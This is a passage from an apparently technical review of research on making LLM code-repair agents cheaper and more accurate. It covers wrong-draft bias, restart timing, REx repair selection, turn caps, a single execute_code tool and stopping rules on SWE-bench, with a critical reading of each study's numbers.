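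Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft answers and asked the models to check the drafts before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Qwen3-32B scored 75.8% without a draft and 54.9% with a wrong one. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition maths problems and by less than a percentage point on another.

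In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, models that saw a wrong draft wrote new solutions that were closer to it in structure than solutions written without it were, even when the models were told the draft was wrong. The prompts contained no test results, which might have helped more than the warning alone.

A long history can hurt an agent's performance. Gao and Peng describe an agent with no turn limit that misread an error in the SymPy maths library, spent dozens of turns fixing exceptions caused by its own edits, and failed after 82 turns. An agent with a limit solved the same task in 35 turns. In ten more runs of each, the limited agent succeeded eight times and the unlimited one four times, but ten runs each are too few to rule out chance.

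### Starting again from scratch

Starting again removes both the failed draft and the history. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, proposed a way to choose the moment. They fit each model's success rate at attempt t to the curve

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the success rate of the first program and λ is the rate of decline. The rate has fallen by θ percent after

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

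attempts, rounded up. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, λ is 0.97, so the rate halves within one attempt and falls by 80% within two. The curve starts with the first program, written for every task, while later attempts cover only the tasks that the model has already failed. Some of the "decay" is therefore just the easy tasks dropping out.

Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts with nine models on HumanEval, allowing six attempts with or without a restart. Restarting at the 80% point improved all nine scores, by 3.5 points on average. Restarting at the 50% point improved seven, with an average gain of 4.0 points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 84.1% to 92.1% with the earlier restart, and its token use fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

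These results support restarting but not the formula for timing it. The researchers calculated the restart points from the same benchmark they used to test them, and they did not try restarting at other times. They also did not test the most obvious alternative, restarting after every failure and never repairing.

For small models, sampling a new program can work better than repairing a failed one. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, fresh sampling solved 25 tasks that a retry with the failed program missed, and the retry solved 7 that fresh sampling missed. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) used tests to find the lines most likely to be faulty and had the model rewrite only those. When only one method succeeded, it was the fresh attempt 40 times and the targeted repair 3 times.

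Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024), avoid setting a restart point in advance. Their method, REx, chooses before every call whether to repair one of the existing programs or write a new one. It estimates the value of repairing a program as

(1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and C sets how much weight h gets. (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but the distribution it uses gives C.)

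With C = 10, a program that passes 90% of the tests starts with a value of 0.83. After nine failed repairs, its value is 0.48, just below the 0.50 of an untried program that passes half the tests. The option of writing a new program also starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.20 after three failures. These values are for ranking the options and are not realistic chances of success. REx also adds randomness, so a low-ranked program may still get another repair.

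With GPT-4 and budgets of up to 300 calls, REx needed about half as many calls as the best alternatives on competition-level APPS problems, and between a half and a fifth as many on a set of program-verification tasks. It saved no calls on introductory APPS problems, where few tasks need a long search, and it usually solved only slightly more problems in the end than the alternatives did. REx also needs tests that give partial credit, so a repository bug with one failing test gives it little basis for ranking patches. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) addresses this by training a model to judge the proposed edit as well as the program's current state.

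### Turn limits for repository agents

Agents that work in repositories don't repair code in distinct rounds, so Gao and Peng limited turns instead. They first ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with no turn limit. They then set caps at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's turn counts, which were 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet. After every action, the agent saw how many turns it had left. In an on-demand version, the agent started with a lower cap and got one extension if it ran out of turns before finishing.

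| Tasks solved out of 100, and total cost | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| Fixed cap, 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| Fixed cap, 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| Fixed cap, 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| On demand, 25th then 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
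| On demand, 50th then 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |

The 75th-percentile cap is the best fixed cap. Without it, Claude solved four more tasks for another $138, or about $35 each, compared with $6.30 per solved task under the cap. Gemini solved two fewer tasks without the cap and cost three times as much. The tightest cap was far too low for Gemini, which produced no patch on 63 tasks. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

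Caps save so much because, under the token-growth formula, each turn reads more tokens than the one before. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, a 57-turn run reads about 1.9 million tokens, close to Claude's average in the unlimited runs. A 100-turn run would read 5.45 million. Stopping it at 64 turns cuts turns by 36% but tokens read by 57%, to 2.34 million. At $3 per million tokens, that saves about $9.30.

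The measured totals follow the same pattern. A 64-turn cap reduced Claude's turns by 13% and its input tokens by 24%. Gao and Peng measured this with prompt caching off. With caching, the saving on the 100-turn run would drop to about $1.

Extending the turn cap on demand cost 6–24% less than giving the agent the same maximum from the start. The abstract's range of 12–24% omits one of Gemini's results. The saving probably comes from telling the agent a lower limit. An agent told that it has 44 turns works faster than one told that it has 52. Gao and Peng instead attribute the saving to a high fixed cap wasting turns on easy tasks, but an agent can finish early under any cap.

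Reminders seem to matter, although Gao and Peng did not run capped agents without them. They estimated the result by counting every unlimited run that exceeded the cap as a failure. By that estimate, Claude would solve 63 tasks with a 64-turn cap without reminders, compared with 71 with them. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because a run that hits the cap may already contain a correct patch, as *SWE-Master* found.

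### One tool instead of many

Giving an agent fewer tools can also change its cost. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all of an agent's tools with one that runs Python and shell commands, so the agent had to write code to read files, edit them and run tests. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks, with three runs of each. The table compares the single tool with whichever was cheaper, the agent's usual tools or a shell without the file-editing tools.

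| Effect of allowing only the code tool | Change in cost (%) | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | −24.6 | 0.0 |
| Computation, Codex | −6.7 | +2.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Code | +14.4 | −1.7 |
| SWE-bench, Codex | −19.9 | +0.3 |

Only the savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are statistically significant, and none of the changes in success are. The median savings in those two cases were about 2 cents and 9 cents per task.

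On SWE-bench, Codex saved money mainly by reading less tool output. It made about 18 model calls per task with either set of tools, but with the cheaper set it combined several searches into one script and printed only the parts it needed. The longest 1% of its tool outputs started at about 17,000 characters with that set, compared with 40,000 with the usual tools.

With a single tool, Claude Code had to write a Python script for each edit, which raised its output tokens by 40%. Most of the extra cost came from tasks it failed. On the 49 tasks it usually solved with every set of tools, using the single tool cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

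The single tool therefore looks most useful for computation and for agents that combine several operations in one script. Removing tools does not by itself lower the cost, since Codex's SWE-bench runs cost 4.8% more with a shell but no file-editing tools than with the usual set.

### Stopping when a run looks finished

A fixed cap is the same for every task, but an agent's own test results can suggest that a particular run is finished. *Done, But Still Working* measured how much agents do after their tests first pass. Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average. In mini-SWE-agent, this extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent then submitted the patch it already had.

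The paper replayed recorded runs to see what different stopping rules would have submitted. Stopping the first time a patch passed cut cost by 24–31% but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points. Waiting until the same patch had passed twice worked better. On 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, this rule cut cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 point, although a loss of more than 2 points could not be ruled out.

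The loss from stopping early is

r·u·δ

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ is how often such a change fixes a wrong patch minus how often it breaks a right one. With the same model in SWE-agent, u was 40% and δ was 0.08. The rule stopped roughly 88% of runs, so the loss was 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, u was only 10% and the loss was 0.3 points over all recorded runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes did more harm than good, so stopping early raised success by 0.9 points. A developer can measure r and u from ordinary runs, but measuring δ requires reliable tests that the agent has not seen.

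Asking the agent to decide when to submit did not work well. When asked at the first pass whether to submit, Qwen said yes in only 6–7% of cases, although its patch was already correct in most of the cases where it continued. Training Qwen on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, worked better, saving an average of 30% and losing 1.2 points over six training runs. The experiments covered only open models, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so frontier agents may behave differently.

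*JevCoder* (2026) uses a separate model to judge whether a successful check means the repair is complete. If it does, a script submits the patch without calling the repair model. With DeepSeek as the repair model, this resolved 45 issues, compared with 39 without guidance, and used 295,000 fewer repair-model tokens per task. That figure doesn't include the judging model's tokens. Reminding the repair model to submit was less reliable, as only half of 32 reminders led to a submission within its next five requests.

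*ExecCritic* (2026) has one agent write a test, which then stays fixed while a repair agent revises its patch up to five times. The loop ends as soon as the patch passes, even if the patch is incorrect. If the repair agent thinks the test is wrong, it may also submit a patch that fails the test.

All these rules end a run only after a test passes, so they save little on runs that never succeed. *Done, But Still Working* estimates that perfect hindsight could save 75% of Qwen's cost in mini-SWE-agent. About half of that would come from stopping as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30% of runs that never produced a correct patch. *JevCoder* tested a rule that ended runs showing no sign of progress, with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B as the model. The agent resolved 27 of 72 tasks, the same number as without the rule.
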